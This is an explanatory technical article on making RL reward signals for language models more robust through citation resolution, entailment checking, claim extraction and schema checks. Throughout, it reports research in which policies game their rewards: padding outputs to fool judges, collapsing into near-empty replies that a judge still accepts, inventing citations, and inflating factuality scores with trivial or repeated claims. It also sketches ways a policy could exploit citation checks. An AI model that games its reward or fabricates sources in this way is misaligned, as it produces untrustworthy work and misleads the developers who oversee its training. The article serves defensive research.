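# Grounding model-based rewards in checkable facts: citations, entailment and required fields

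## What a model-based reward is and why it is tied to checkable facts

A large language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it to give answers that people want. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a scoring procedure assigns the answer a number, and the training code adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The number is the reward, the model in training is the policy, and each complete output it samples for a prompt is a rollout.

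For some tasks, such as arithmetic problems, a few lines of code can compute the reward by comparing the policy's answer with the one right answer. Nobody can write such a program for a literature summary or for advice on a contract, so developers use another model to do the scoring. A judge is a language model that scores another model's output, either by following a prompt or after training for the purpose. A learned reward model also scores output, but it returns only a number and is usually trained on pairs of answers that people have compared. A model-based reward is a training signal computed by a judge or a learned reward model instead of a fixed rule. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) calls judges, reward models and rules all "proxy rewards", because each stands in for a true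 reward that the training code has no access to.

A model-based reward is a stand-in, so its score can rise without the answers getting better. One remedy is to tie the score to properties that someone can check: whether a citation leads to a real source, whether that source supports the claim beside it, and whether the answer has all its required fields. These checks matter because training uses the score to adjust the model's weights.

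### From a score to a change in the model

A widely used route is GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. For one prompt the policy samples a group of G rollouts. The judge or reward model scores each, giving rewards r₁ to r_G. The training code then computes an advantage for every rollout, which measures how far it stands above or below its own group:

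$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Two other terms restrain the update. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one update, and a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself.

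If a judge scores four rollouts 2, 2, 2 and 4, the mean is 2.5 and the sample standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +1.5. If the last rollout scored higher because it cites an authoritative-looking report that does not exist, the update makes all of that rollout more likely, including the invented reference. The size of the judge's preference hardly matters. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 2.1 have a mean of 2.025 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives the same advantages.

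That last quirk comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) sets a minimum value for the divisor, which also handles the case where all the scores are equal and the standard deviation is zero. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes a proposal to drop the division. Doing so gives less weight to questions where nearly every rollout fails and a few succeed, which may be the questions the model can learn most from.

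### Why the score alone is unsafe

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of three parts: the true reward, a bias term, and noise. The bias might favor long answers or flattery. Reward hacking is then training that raises the average bias while the average true reward stays flat or falls. The advantage formula subtracts the group mean, which cancels any bias that all the rollouts share equally, so uniform overscoring does little harm. Bias that differs between rollouts remains, and the policy can learn to produce more of whatever the judge overscores.

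Ackermann and colleagues measured how far rule-based and model-based correctness rewards can diverge on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They trained their smaller policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with a GRPO variant that leaves out the standard deviation, sampling eight rollouts per problem. In one arm, a rule compared the final answer with the key. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge from the same model family received the problem, the correct solution, and the policy's answer and reasoning, and gave a score from 1 to 5. Both arms also used separate rewards for correct formatting.

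With no constraint on the policy, the judge's score rose sharply, while true accuracy on the test problems peaked early and then fell. The policy had begun padding its output with extra brackets and new tags. Test accuracy after training was as follows.

| Reward used in training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Rule, no restraint | 52.1% | 72.9% |
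| Judge, no restraint | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The larger policy finished far below where it had started. The smaller one still gained on its untrained self, but got less than half of what the rule gave it. Gradient regularization, the remedy under test, penalises large gradients and so steers training towards regions where small changes to the weights barely move the reward. The reasoning is that a judge's mistakes often sit on sharp peaks of its score. It recovered a good part of the loss in both cases and closed the gap to the rule in neither. (Each figure for the smaller policy averages three runs; the larger policy has no such repeats.)

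This is uncomfortable because the judge's job was easy. It had the correct solution in its prompt and needed to do little more than compare. Larger judges can fail too: *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a run in which the policy collapsed into near-empty replies that a 72-billion-parameter judge kept accepting, even though it also had reference answers.

Collapse is not inevitable, though. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, ran GRPO 36 times against seven judges and saw exploitation in 12 runs, all with flawed answers planted in the policy's earlier fine-tuning. Three control runs without planting showed none in 300 steps. They argue that a judge's flaw matters only if the policy happens to produce outputs that exploit it. They multiply the rate at which the policy produces a bad pattern by the judge's false-positive rate (the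 share of such outputs it wrongly passes) and by the number of rollouts per step. Without planting, the policy produced any of the known bad patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so there was almost no bad behavior to reinforce.

Problem difficulty also mattered, since exploitation appeared only on hard problems. On those, an accepted fake is often the only success in its group, so it gets a large advantage, as in the four-rollout example. By the paper's formula, a single accepted rollout among eight gets an advantage of about 2.5, while each accepted rollout gets roughly 0.5 when six of the eight pass. The policies were small and the runs short, so the control runs are weak evidence of how long a large production run would stay free of exploitation.

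A judge can also do damage when the policy isn't gaming it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", over 814 runs. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions that never appeared in training, the policy then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. When the words "I don't know" were blocked, it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it had not forgotten the capitals. Neither accuracy nor the refusal rate revealed the loss. That was the strictest setting in the study, but at a milder one, two of four judges still caused the policy to lose 38% and 42% of the category. Rejecting a good output is a false negative, and false negatives do the most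 harm when they cluster on one kind of question. A check added to the reward is another grader whose false negatives can cluster in this way.

### Three checks on one answer

Yue and Vance found that a grader's information about single answers hardly carries over to new questions, but the effect of rewarding an answer's *form* does. In 8 of 8 runs, a grader that rewarded length got longer answers on new questions. Because a citation has form as well as content, a judge that rewards how citations look will probably get more citations that look right, which is a good reason to check their content.

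Suppose the policy is prompted to say when the first Tay Bridge fell, in a reply with three fields: an answer, the web address of a source, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The policy answers that the bridge collapsed in a storm on 28 December 1879, killing everyone on the train crossing it. It adds the address of an encyclopedia page and a confidence of 0.9.

Checking the structure requires a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields an output must have and their types. A program uses it to confirm that the three fields are present and that the confidence is a number in the allowed range. The program doesn't check whether the answer is correct, so it would also accept "1066".

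Citation resolution tests whether a reference leads to a source that exists. A program can run this test too, by requesting the web address or, for sources such as journal articles, by searching an index of known references. A reference can pass even if the source is unrelated to the claim it is meant to support.

A source entails a claim if a reader who accepts the source text must also accept the claim. A claim is the smallest statement that is checked on its own. A model called a support checker runs the entailment check. It takes the source text and a claim and returns how likely the source is to support the claim. The Tay Bridge answer contains at least two claims, one about the date and one about the deaths. If the encyclopedia page gives the date but has nothing about the passengers, the claim about the deaths should fail even though it is true, because this check, like the other two,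 doesn't test truth directly.

In practice, some checks use both a program and a model. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes RewardAgent, a system built on top of an ordinary reward model. A language model reads the instruction, picks out hard constraints such as a length limit, and writes a Python script to test each one. An interpreter runs the script, so the verdict is repeatable, but a model chose what to test. A program-run check can still do harm even if it never misreads anything. In the rule-based arm of the experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, the unrestrained small policy concentrated on the easier formatting reward and ended at 52.1% accuracy, against 56.2% with gradient regularization.

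The entailment check deserves even more suspicion because its verdict comes from a model. Grounding a reward in sources replaces a broad question (is this a good answer?) with a narrow one (does this passage support this sentence?). This helps because the checker doesn't have to judge style or usefulness, and a person can usually find its errors by reading two short texts. But the judges that failed in the arithmetic experiments also had a narrow question and a reference to answer it from. A narrow question makes a verdict easier to audit, but it doesn't make the verdict safe to optimise against, and a policy can raise its support scores simply by copying from its source.

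The verdict also depends on the text the checker is given. On JudgeBench, where a system must pick the better of two answers, RewardAgent chose correctly 68.2% of the time when its factuality check relied on what GPT-4o mini already knew, and 60.7% when it used a search engine. Peng and colleagues suspect that noise in the retrieved pages caused the drop. Search slightly improved accuracy when RewardAgent used a Llama model instead, so retrieving sources can help but does not guarantee a better verdict.

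Entailment scoring comes from research on automatic summarization. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, a 2022 survey by Li, Wu and colleagues, reports that about 30% of system outputs had factual consistency problems. In 2019, Falke and co-workers found the source sentence that most strongly entailed each summary sentence and averaged the scores, but off-the-shelf entailment models did poorly at this. FactCC instead trained a classifier on automatically edited sentences, and SummaC later returned to sentence-by-sentence comparison, with a learned method for combining the scores. Grounded rewards have a second origin in question answering with quoted evidence, where a model returns a passage with its answer so that a reader can compare the two.

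### Scoring, filtering and training

How much error is acceptable in a check depends on how its result is used. Peng and colleagues use the same system, RewardAgent, in three ways. When it is used in a benchmark, the checks score existing answers, so a mistake changes the reported score but not the answers.

In filtering, the policy samples several outputs, 32 in their experiments, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This favors outputs that the check scores too high, but only among those the policy would have produced anyway. If one output in a thousand fools the check and always gets the highest score, the system will keep such an output about 3% of the time, no matter how long the filter runs.

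They also used the scores to choose the preferred answer in pairs for training, a one-off selection made before the policy starts to change. By contrast, in reinforcement learning with GRPO, each batch of scores changes the policy that samples the next batch. The one-in-a-thousand answer earns a large advantage, so the policy produces it more often and it is rewarded again. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, which sampled 256 rollouts per step, a flaw took hold after the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for it. The policy's outputs also become less like those on which the judge was tested. *DeepSeekMath* cautioned that an old reward model may no longer be adequate for the current policy, and tried retraining it as the policy trained. A survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), still lists judge robustness under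 sustained optimisation as an open problem.

Of the three uses, only training repeatedly optimises against a check, but repeated optimisation can do the same damage without updating the model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that improved its prompts automatically against a judge. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser ended up surrounding every rationale with boilerplate full of them. A developer who spends a week tuning prompts against a support checker is in much the same position as one who trains against it.

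## Splitting an answer into claims and matching them to citations

A support checker takes a source and a claim, but an answer is running text, so a program or a model first has to split it into claims and match them to their citations. An error at this stage looks like an error by the policy. If the extraction step attaches a claim to the wrong source, the checker will correctly report no support, and training will penalize a good sentence.

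### Whole sentences or smaller claims

The earlier Tay Bridge answer can be written as one sentence: "The bridge collapsed in a storm on 28 December 1879, killing everyone on the train crossing it." The cited page might confirm the collapse, the storm and the date but never mention a train.

| Unit | Claims | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| The collapse (with storm and date); the deaths | 2 | 1 | 50% |
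| It collapsed; in a storm; on that date; a train was crossing; everyone aboard died | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| The same five, plus "the Tay Bridge existed" | 6 | 4 | 67% |

The answer and the source are the same in every row. Splitting a failing sentence into smaller claims shows where the problem is, but there is no obvious point at which to stop splitting. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York, which can be split into one claim per state and then further, into claims such as "California exists". They cite earlier studies in which finer splitting did not consistently improve fact-checking, and they leave fineness out of their criteria for a good claim. *AtomCite* (2026), a system for checking page-level citations, checks each parsed claim against its cited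 page without splitting it further.

The choice of unit may matter less on average than the table suggests. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scored biographies written by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using a standard splitting prompt and one that produces finer claims. The share of supported claims was 54.0% with the standard prompt and 53.9% with the finer one. But an average over many biographies can hide large shifts in single answers. Because GRPO compares single answers, a developer should at least use the same unit for every rollout in a group.

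### Making a claim stand alone

Suppose another answer says of the bridge, "It fell the following year." A checker can't verify that sentence without the surrounding paragraph, so the extraction step has to replace "it" with the bridge's name and "the following year" with the year, giving "The first Tay Bridge fell in 1879."

Scope is harder to restore, because a claim can seem complete without it. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith argues for government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense on its own, but a search might turn up his opposition to regulating AI. The checker would then reject a claim that wasn't in the original sentence.

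The extraction method Claimify runs a language model over each sentence three times, with neighboring sentences as context. The first pass removes content that can't be verified. The second looks for ambiguity, as in "They will update the policy next year", where the people, the policy and the year are all unclear. If readers with the same context would probably agree on a meaning, the model rewrites the sentence. If not, the method drops the whole sentence, even when parts of it are clear. The third pass splits what remains into claims and puts inferred context in square brackets to distinguish it from what the answer stated. Dropping ambiguous sentences is sensible for a fact-checker, but in a reward it could encourage vague answers, because the dropped sentences are never checked.

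To measure lost context, Metropolitansky and Larson had a model write the fullest version of each claim, searched for evidence for the short and full versions separately, and compared the verdicts. Across four extraction methods and two search engines, the verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. In most of these cases, the short claim passed and the full one failed. For another 7% to 10% of claims, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short claim didn't support the full one. For example, a search for "Miller has been described as an architect" might find a man who designs buildings, when the sentence was about the architect of an immigration policy. These rates probably overstate the problem for citation checks, because the source is fixed and a search can't bring in evidence about a different person.

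They also measured what each method added and missed, on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot:

| Method | Claims that the text does not entail | Checkable details missed | Uncheckable details turned into claims | Verdicts changed by lost context (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 1.0% | 12.4% | 11.2% | 11.5% |
| DnD | 10.9% | 7.8% | 80.5% | 13.0% |
| SAFE | 3.4% | 12.6% | 73.8% | 12.5% |
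| VeriScore | 0.8% | 43.9% | 3.1% | 11.9% |

About one DnD claim in nine did not follow from the text it came from, so a reward built on DnD would sometimes penalise the policy for things it hadn't written. VeriScore's claims almost always follow from the text, but they miss close to half of the checkable detail, and a policy could make errors in that half without lowering its reward. Claimify best balances accuracy and coverage in this comparison, though its designers ran it. GPT-4o did both the extraction and most of the grading, and the researchers disagreed with five of the 80 entailment labels they checked by hand. Newer models may well extract better, so it is safer to measure one's own extractor than to predict its errors from these rates.

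### Reading the citations

The simplest way to find citations is pattern matching, in which a program scans the text for strings that look like web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, extracted addresses this way from stored reports. That was enough to test whether the addresses worked, but a list of addresses doesn't show which claim each one was cited for.

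Academic references need more work because their formats vary so much. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes two stages. The first uses patterns to find author-year mentions, numbered reference lists, and web addresses or DOIs (the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to articles). The second splits each string into authors, title, journal, year and DOI. An error here can garble a real paper's title and make the paper look invented. *GhostCite* (2026) guards against this by having a language model parse the raw string again when a reference fails verification, then repeating the search before calling the reference invalid.

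Many models write their answers in markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and lists. A parser can turn markdown into a syntax tree, in which every paragraph, link and footnote is a separate node. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built such a parser to evaluate research reports. It first tidies the spacing and removes blocks of code, where a bracketed number is usually an index and not a citation. It then collects inline links, bare URLs, footnotes and numbered references from the tree, expanding a range such as [1-3] into three citations. Finally, it merges duplicate URLs into one list and splits the text into sentences. It uses no language model, so the same report always gives the same result. That result can still be wrong, and the paper gives no error rate for the parser.

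A developer who controls the search tool can skip much of this. For their second dataset, Rao and colleagues took the web addresses from structured fields in the responses of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google search interfaces. Such fields don't require the program to detect where an address ends. But a field that lists search results may include pages the answer never relied on, so the developer still has to know what the field records. Anthropic's separate citations interface returns the exact passage of the source document that each reference points to.

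Another option is to use a language model. *ReportBench* (2025) prompts a model to return each cited statement with its source's address, repeating the statement if it has several sources. This copes with untidy formatting, but the model may alter a statement as it copies it. With any method, the citation marker has to be removed before the checker reads the claim. *SemanticCite* (2025) describes removing brackets and citation numbers while keeping the numbers that belong to the claim, which are often the easiest part to verify.

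### Which sentences a citation covers

Readers will disagree about which sentences a citation covers when it comes at the end of a short paragraph, as in "Thomas Bouch designed the first Tay Bridge. It opened in 1878. It fell the following year. [1]" The citation could apply to only the last sentence or to all three.

If the citation marker covers only the last sentence, and the source describes the disaster but not the design or the opening, the answer scores 100% because the source supports its one cited claim. If the marker covers the whole paragraph, the source supports only one of three claims. If the source instead gives all three facts, the answer gets full marks under the broad reading, but under the narrow reading two properly sourced sentences count as uncited claims, which a reward may penalise.

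Onweller and colleagues chose the broad reading. Their parser applies a closing citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage, on the grounds that language models commonly cite this way. Some of the unsupported claims they found may therefore come from the parsing rule rather than the models.

Researchers studied which text a citation covers before language models began citing sources. *Approaches for Enriching and Improving Textual Knowledge Bases* (2018) describes earlier work on scientific articles, including a method that classified each word as inside or outside a citation's span, and reports that techniques from that field work less well on Wikipedia. *Fine Grained Citation Span for References in Wikipedia* (2017) reports that a citation in a Wikipedia article is most likely to cover text in the same sentence as its marker or close to it, but that position alone doesn't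 give the best results. This limits fixed rules such as "everything before the marker", which use only position.

*RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking scientific manuscripts, uses a language model to decide which text each citation supports. If a sentence has two citations, the model assigns each one its own span of text, so in "X achieves 95% [1], while Y runs in 10ms [2]" the first citation covers only the 95% claim. The model also records sentences before and after the citation that rely on the same source, and the tool verifies them together with the cited span. This handles more cases than a fixed rule can, but it adds another model whose mistakes affect the score.

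For training, it is easier to make the policy mark the text each citation covers. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent to wrap each cited claim in a pair of tags carrying the source's identifier. A few lines of code can then extract the claims without interpretation, and everything outside the tags counts as uncited. However, the policy chooses where to put the tags, so it can leave the riskiest half of a sentence outside them. Whether this earns it a higher reward depends on how the reward treats uncited text.

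### When an uncited statement counts against the answer

A reward that scores only cited claims would give full marks to an answer with one well-supported citation and twenty unsourced claims. But requiring a citation for every sentence would penalize sentences that don't need one, such as "This section turns to costs". Scoring an answer therefore requires deciding which uncited statements need a source.

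Zhu and colleagues use a judge to decide whether an uncited sentence needs a citation. The judge receives the question, the full answer and the sentence, and replies yes or no. It is prompted to answer yes if the sentence introduces a concrete fact, a result, a number, a comparison or an attribution, and no if the sentence is an introduction, a transition, a restatement of the question, or a summary of claims that already have citations. A sentence that needs a citation scores 0, and one that doesn't scores 1 and still counts in the average.

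The effect on the score is large. For example, an answer might have ten claims: four cited and fully supported, three factual but uncited, and three transitions.

- Counting only the cited claims gives 4 out of 4, or 100%.
- Counting the claims that need a citation gives 4 out of 7, or 57%.
- The DeepRubric rule gives 7 out of 10, or 70%, because the transitions earn full marks.

Under the DeepRubric rule, adding ten more transitions, each counted separately, would raise the answer's score to 17 out of 20, or 85%, with no new sources. Leaving exempt sentences out of the count would prevent this. The judge's errors also affect the score directly. If it wrongly exempts one of the three uncited facts in the original answer, the score rises from 70% to 80%. The exemption for summaries looks especially risky because a closing sentence that overstates the cited findings resembles a summary, and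 once the judge exempts it, the citation reward never compares it with a source.

ReportBench's prompt for finding uncited statements excludes opinions, vague statements and common knowledge. The DeepRubric prompt makes no exception for common knowledge, so "Paris is the capital of France" would probably need a citation in DeepRubric but not in ReportBench. Citation scores from the two can't be compared without knowing this difference.

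People also find it difficult to decide which sentences contain a factual claim. When Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators mark these sentences, agreement in the first practice round was 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It reached 0.72 after practice and discussion. They then tested a published classification prompt, Factcheck-GPT, against the final labels. It identified 96.1% of the factual sentences but also flagged 43.5% of the others. A judge that flagged sentences as needing citations with the same false-positive rate would train a policy to attach sources to its opinions.

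### True claims that add nothing

Even when a checker uses the right claims and sources, a policy can raise its share of supported claims by adding statements that are sure to pass. FActScore, a widely used metric, splits a text into claims and reports the share that a knowledge source supports. Jiang and colleagues point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect FActScore by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times.

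They tested the weakness by fine-tuning two models, Mistral and GPT-2 (a much weaker model from 2019), to write bad biographies. Some biographies were full of trivial facts, and others repeated the same easy fact in different words.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
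| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.35% |

On the plain metric, GPT-2 scored 28 points higher writing platitudes than Mistral did writing real biographies. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to generate at least one correct fact before it can repeat it.

CORE, their remedy, sits between splitting and checking and selects which claims count. It gives each claim *i* a weight *w* and picks the set with the largest total weight, under two constraints. No selected claim may entail another, which removes paraphrases. And at least a set share of the selected claims must follow from the passages they came from, which limits the damage from bad extraction. The weight measures how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only platitudes about the topic:

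$$w_i = \min_{h \in H} \left[-\log p(c_i \mid h)\right]$$

Here *H* is a list of statements true of almost any topic of that type, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A trained model estimates the probability *p* of the claim *cᵢ* given each statement. A claim with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of about 4.6. A platitude that conflicts with nothing else would be kept despite its low weight, so the working version also discards any claim that the list entails.

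The weights also partly undo the splitting. Suppose an answer hedges by saying that a tossed coin landed both heads and tails. If this is split into two claims, one of them is always true, so the answer gets half marks. CORE keeps a combined claim whole when it is less probable than it would be if its parts were independent. A coin can't land both ways, so CORE keeps this claim whole and the answer scores 0.

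Zhu and colleagues use a much cruder filter, based on length. Part of their citation reward discounts cited claims with fewer than four words (or similar units) or fewer than 18 characters, so a claim that says nothing, such as "The bridge was a bridge", can still pass.

CORE also lowered the scores of ordinary text, by less than six points in most of the tests but by 12 on medical questions. Jiang and colleagues had no human ratings to show whether the original or the lowered scores were more accurate. CORE also measures only precision, so an answer with one correct and informative claim can still score 100%, and some other part of the reward has to favor completeness. They did not train a policy against the CORE-adjusted score. The bad biographies came from models trained to exploit plain FActScore, whereas training against CORE would reward a policy for exploiting the errors of CORE's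 own entailment and probability models.

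## Checking that a citation leads to a real source

Once each claim has a citation, a program can test whether the cited source exists. A judge that skips this test may reward invented references. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open-weights checkpoints, some of them base models and others trained further. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invented references in the further-trained models but not in the base models. A preference model given only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed, preferred the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, largely because they cited more. The study doesn't prove that rewards caused the invention, because a model that had only learned to follow instructions would also try to produce the references a user asks for.

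### A closed store of passages

Checking that a citation leads to a real source is easiest when the policy answers from passages that a search tool has already retrieved, each with an identifier such as S3. The program looks up each identifier cited in the answer among the retrieved passages. If an answer cites S1, S3 and S9, but the passages are numbered only up to S7, the share of citations that resolve is two thirds. The reward for the research agent in *DR Tulu* (2025) includes a share of this kind.

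This lookup needs no network and makes no errors if the program checks each rollout's citations against the passages that rollout retrieved. If the rollouts share one store, an identifier can pass even though the rollout that cited it never retrieved the passage.

The test is also easy to satisfy because the identifiers are in the policy's context. The policy can get a full score by attaching any of them to any sentence, or by citing one valid passage repeatedly. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents to write peer reviews and rebuttals, penalizes outputs with more than 3.5 citations per source.

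### Requesting a web address

The open web has no complete list of valid addresses, so the program has to send a request to the server. Rao and colleagues first send a HEAD request, which retrieves a page's headers without its content. If the server rejects that kind of request, they send a GET request, which retrieves the page itself. The server returns a three-digit status code.

| Reply | Usual meaning | What a checker can conclude |
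|---|---|---|
| 200 | The server returned a page | Live, unless the page is an error message |
| 404 | The server has no page at this address | Dead or invented |
| 403 | The server refuses the request | Undecided; often a block on automated visitors |
| 429 | Too many requests | Undecided; wait and try again |
| 500 to 599, or no connection | A fault at the server or on the way | Undecided; try again later |

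A 404 reply can mean that a page has disappeared or that it never existed. To tell which, Rao and colleagues query the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. They classify the address as stale if the archive has a copy from any date, and as invented otherwise.

A reward should penalize an invented address more than a stale one, because the policy made up the invented address itself. A stale address may come from an out-of-date search index, and the policy could hardly have detected that the page was gone.

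The archive hasn't saved every page, so the method counts a real page's address as invented if the page went offline before the archive copied it. Rao and colleagues call their rates of invention conservative lower bounds, but this error raises them.

### How often addresses fail

Rao and colleagues applied the method to two sets of answers. One set, DRBench, has 100 research questions in Chinese and English, with answers that other researchers had already collected. The paper gives DRBench's size as 53,090 addresses, although the ten systems it analyzes account for only 23,269. The percentages below are shares of all the addresses each system cited.

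| System | Addresses | Not resolving | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
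| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Between 3% and 13% of addresses were invented, and between 5% and 18% didn't resolve. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

Access to search didn't stop models from inventing addresses. For four of the OpenAI models, the archive had no record of any of the failed addresses, which suggests that these models were writing addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results. The two deep research agents differ too much for the number of citations to fully explain the gap. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't inspect either system.

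Specialists in 32 fields wrote the questions in the second set, ExpertQA, and the models' answers contained 168,021 addresses. The share that didn't resolve was 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's share ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. A reward that treated every dead link as a fault would therefore penalize medical answers most, partly because medical websites change so often.

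### What happens when the model can call the checker

Rao and colleagues packaged the method as urlhealth, an 83-line Python program, and let three models call it while answering 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The share of addresses that didn't resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse. It called the checker but kept proposing addresses that had already failed the check, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers weren't live.

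The rates below 1% count only addresses that urlhealth could confirm as broken. It returned "unknown" for 20.2% of the addresses Claude proposed, 19.7% of GPT-5.1's and 10.3% of Gemini's. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown addresses from the models' uncorrected answers in an automated browser. About 32% loaded normally, 57% led to a paywall or some other block on a working site, and 11% were dead. If each model's unknown addresses included the same share of dead pages after correction as before, another 1.4% to 2.2% of the addresses were broken, which is more than the confirmed failures for any of the three models.

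### Blocked pages and pages that only look real

Most of the unknown replies were 403s, many from academic publishers such as ScienceDirect and MDPI. Rao and colleagues report that 99.7% of the 403 addresses in their browser test were "not dead". But 83.8% still showed a block, so for those the test established only that the website was working. A site that blocks automated visitors may send the same reply for a real article and for an invented address on the same domain.

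A developer has no good way to score a citation whose page returns a 403 error. If it counts as a pass, the policy can earn reward by inventing addresses on publishers' sites. If it counts as a failure, training pushes the policy away from citing academic journals. Leaving it out of the score avoids both errors, but then the policy can escape penalties for bad citations by using addresses that return a 403. For journal articles, searching a bibliographic index is better than repeatedly requesting the page.

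The choice of how to count blocked addresses can change the measured failure rate considerably. Reddit blocks rapid automated requests, and 18.2% of GPT-5.1's addresses led there. Rao and colleagues spot-checked some of these by hand and counted all the Reddit addresses as live, which gives the 8.5% failure rate. Leaving Reddit out raises the rate to 10.4%, and counting every Reddit address as broken raises it to 26.7%.

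Some sites make the opposite error and return code 200 with a "not found" page. A checker that reads only the status code, as urlhealth does, will pass this page. A HEAD request won't help because it doesn't fetch the text. The checker has to load the page and look for an error message, or request a nonsense address on the same site and compare the two pages. If they are nearly identical, the first is probably an error page too. Rao and colleagues used a browser only on the unknown addresses, so their results don't show how many of the "live" pages were actually error pages.

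### Remembering earlier verdicts

Rollouts for the same prompt often cite the same page, so a training program needs a cache of earlier verdicts. This saves requests and keeps the comparison within a group fair. Without a cache, a page that passed for one rollout could fail for another because of a brief timeout, and GRPO would give the second rollout a lower advantage as a result.

The cache shouldn't keep timeouts or 429 replies for long, or a minute of network trouble could leave a working page marked as dead for the rest of the run. Even correct verdicts go out of date. Onweller and colleagues trace link failures to missing pages, blocked access and timeouts, and note that the content of a live page can also change. Saving the page's text with the verdict lets the support checker read exactly what the program found.

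A checker that relies on web search can also get worse during a run. Naboulsi's judge looked up references this way, and when its searches began to fail partway through the study, it labeled real works as invented. Rechecking a few known references at regular intervals would reveal such a change.

### Matching a reference to a bibliographic record

Many references have no web address, only authors, a title, a journal and a year. A program can search for these in Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, or in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works. It then has to decide whether the closest record describes the same work.

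Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford student's project report, gives a complete procedure, adapted from the open-source tool *CheckIfExist* (2026). If the reference has a DOI, the program looks it up in Crossref and compares the titles. If there is no DOI or the lookup fails, it searches both indexes by title and author, and scores each candidate:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2t + a}{3} + y + 0.3j$$

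Here *t*, *a* and *j* measure how closely the title, authors and journal match, from 0 to 100. The year bonus *y* is 40 for an exact match, 15 for a difference of one year and 5 for two. The reference passes if both the score and the title similarity clear 70.

One common way to measure title similarity is to count the single-character changes that turn one title into the other, divide by the length of the longer title, and subtract from 1. "Effects of aspirin in men" becomes "Effects of aspirin in mice" with three changes in 26 characters, so the similarity is about 0.88, or 88 out of 100. The titles would clear the threshold even though they would belong to different papers.

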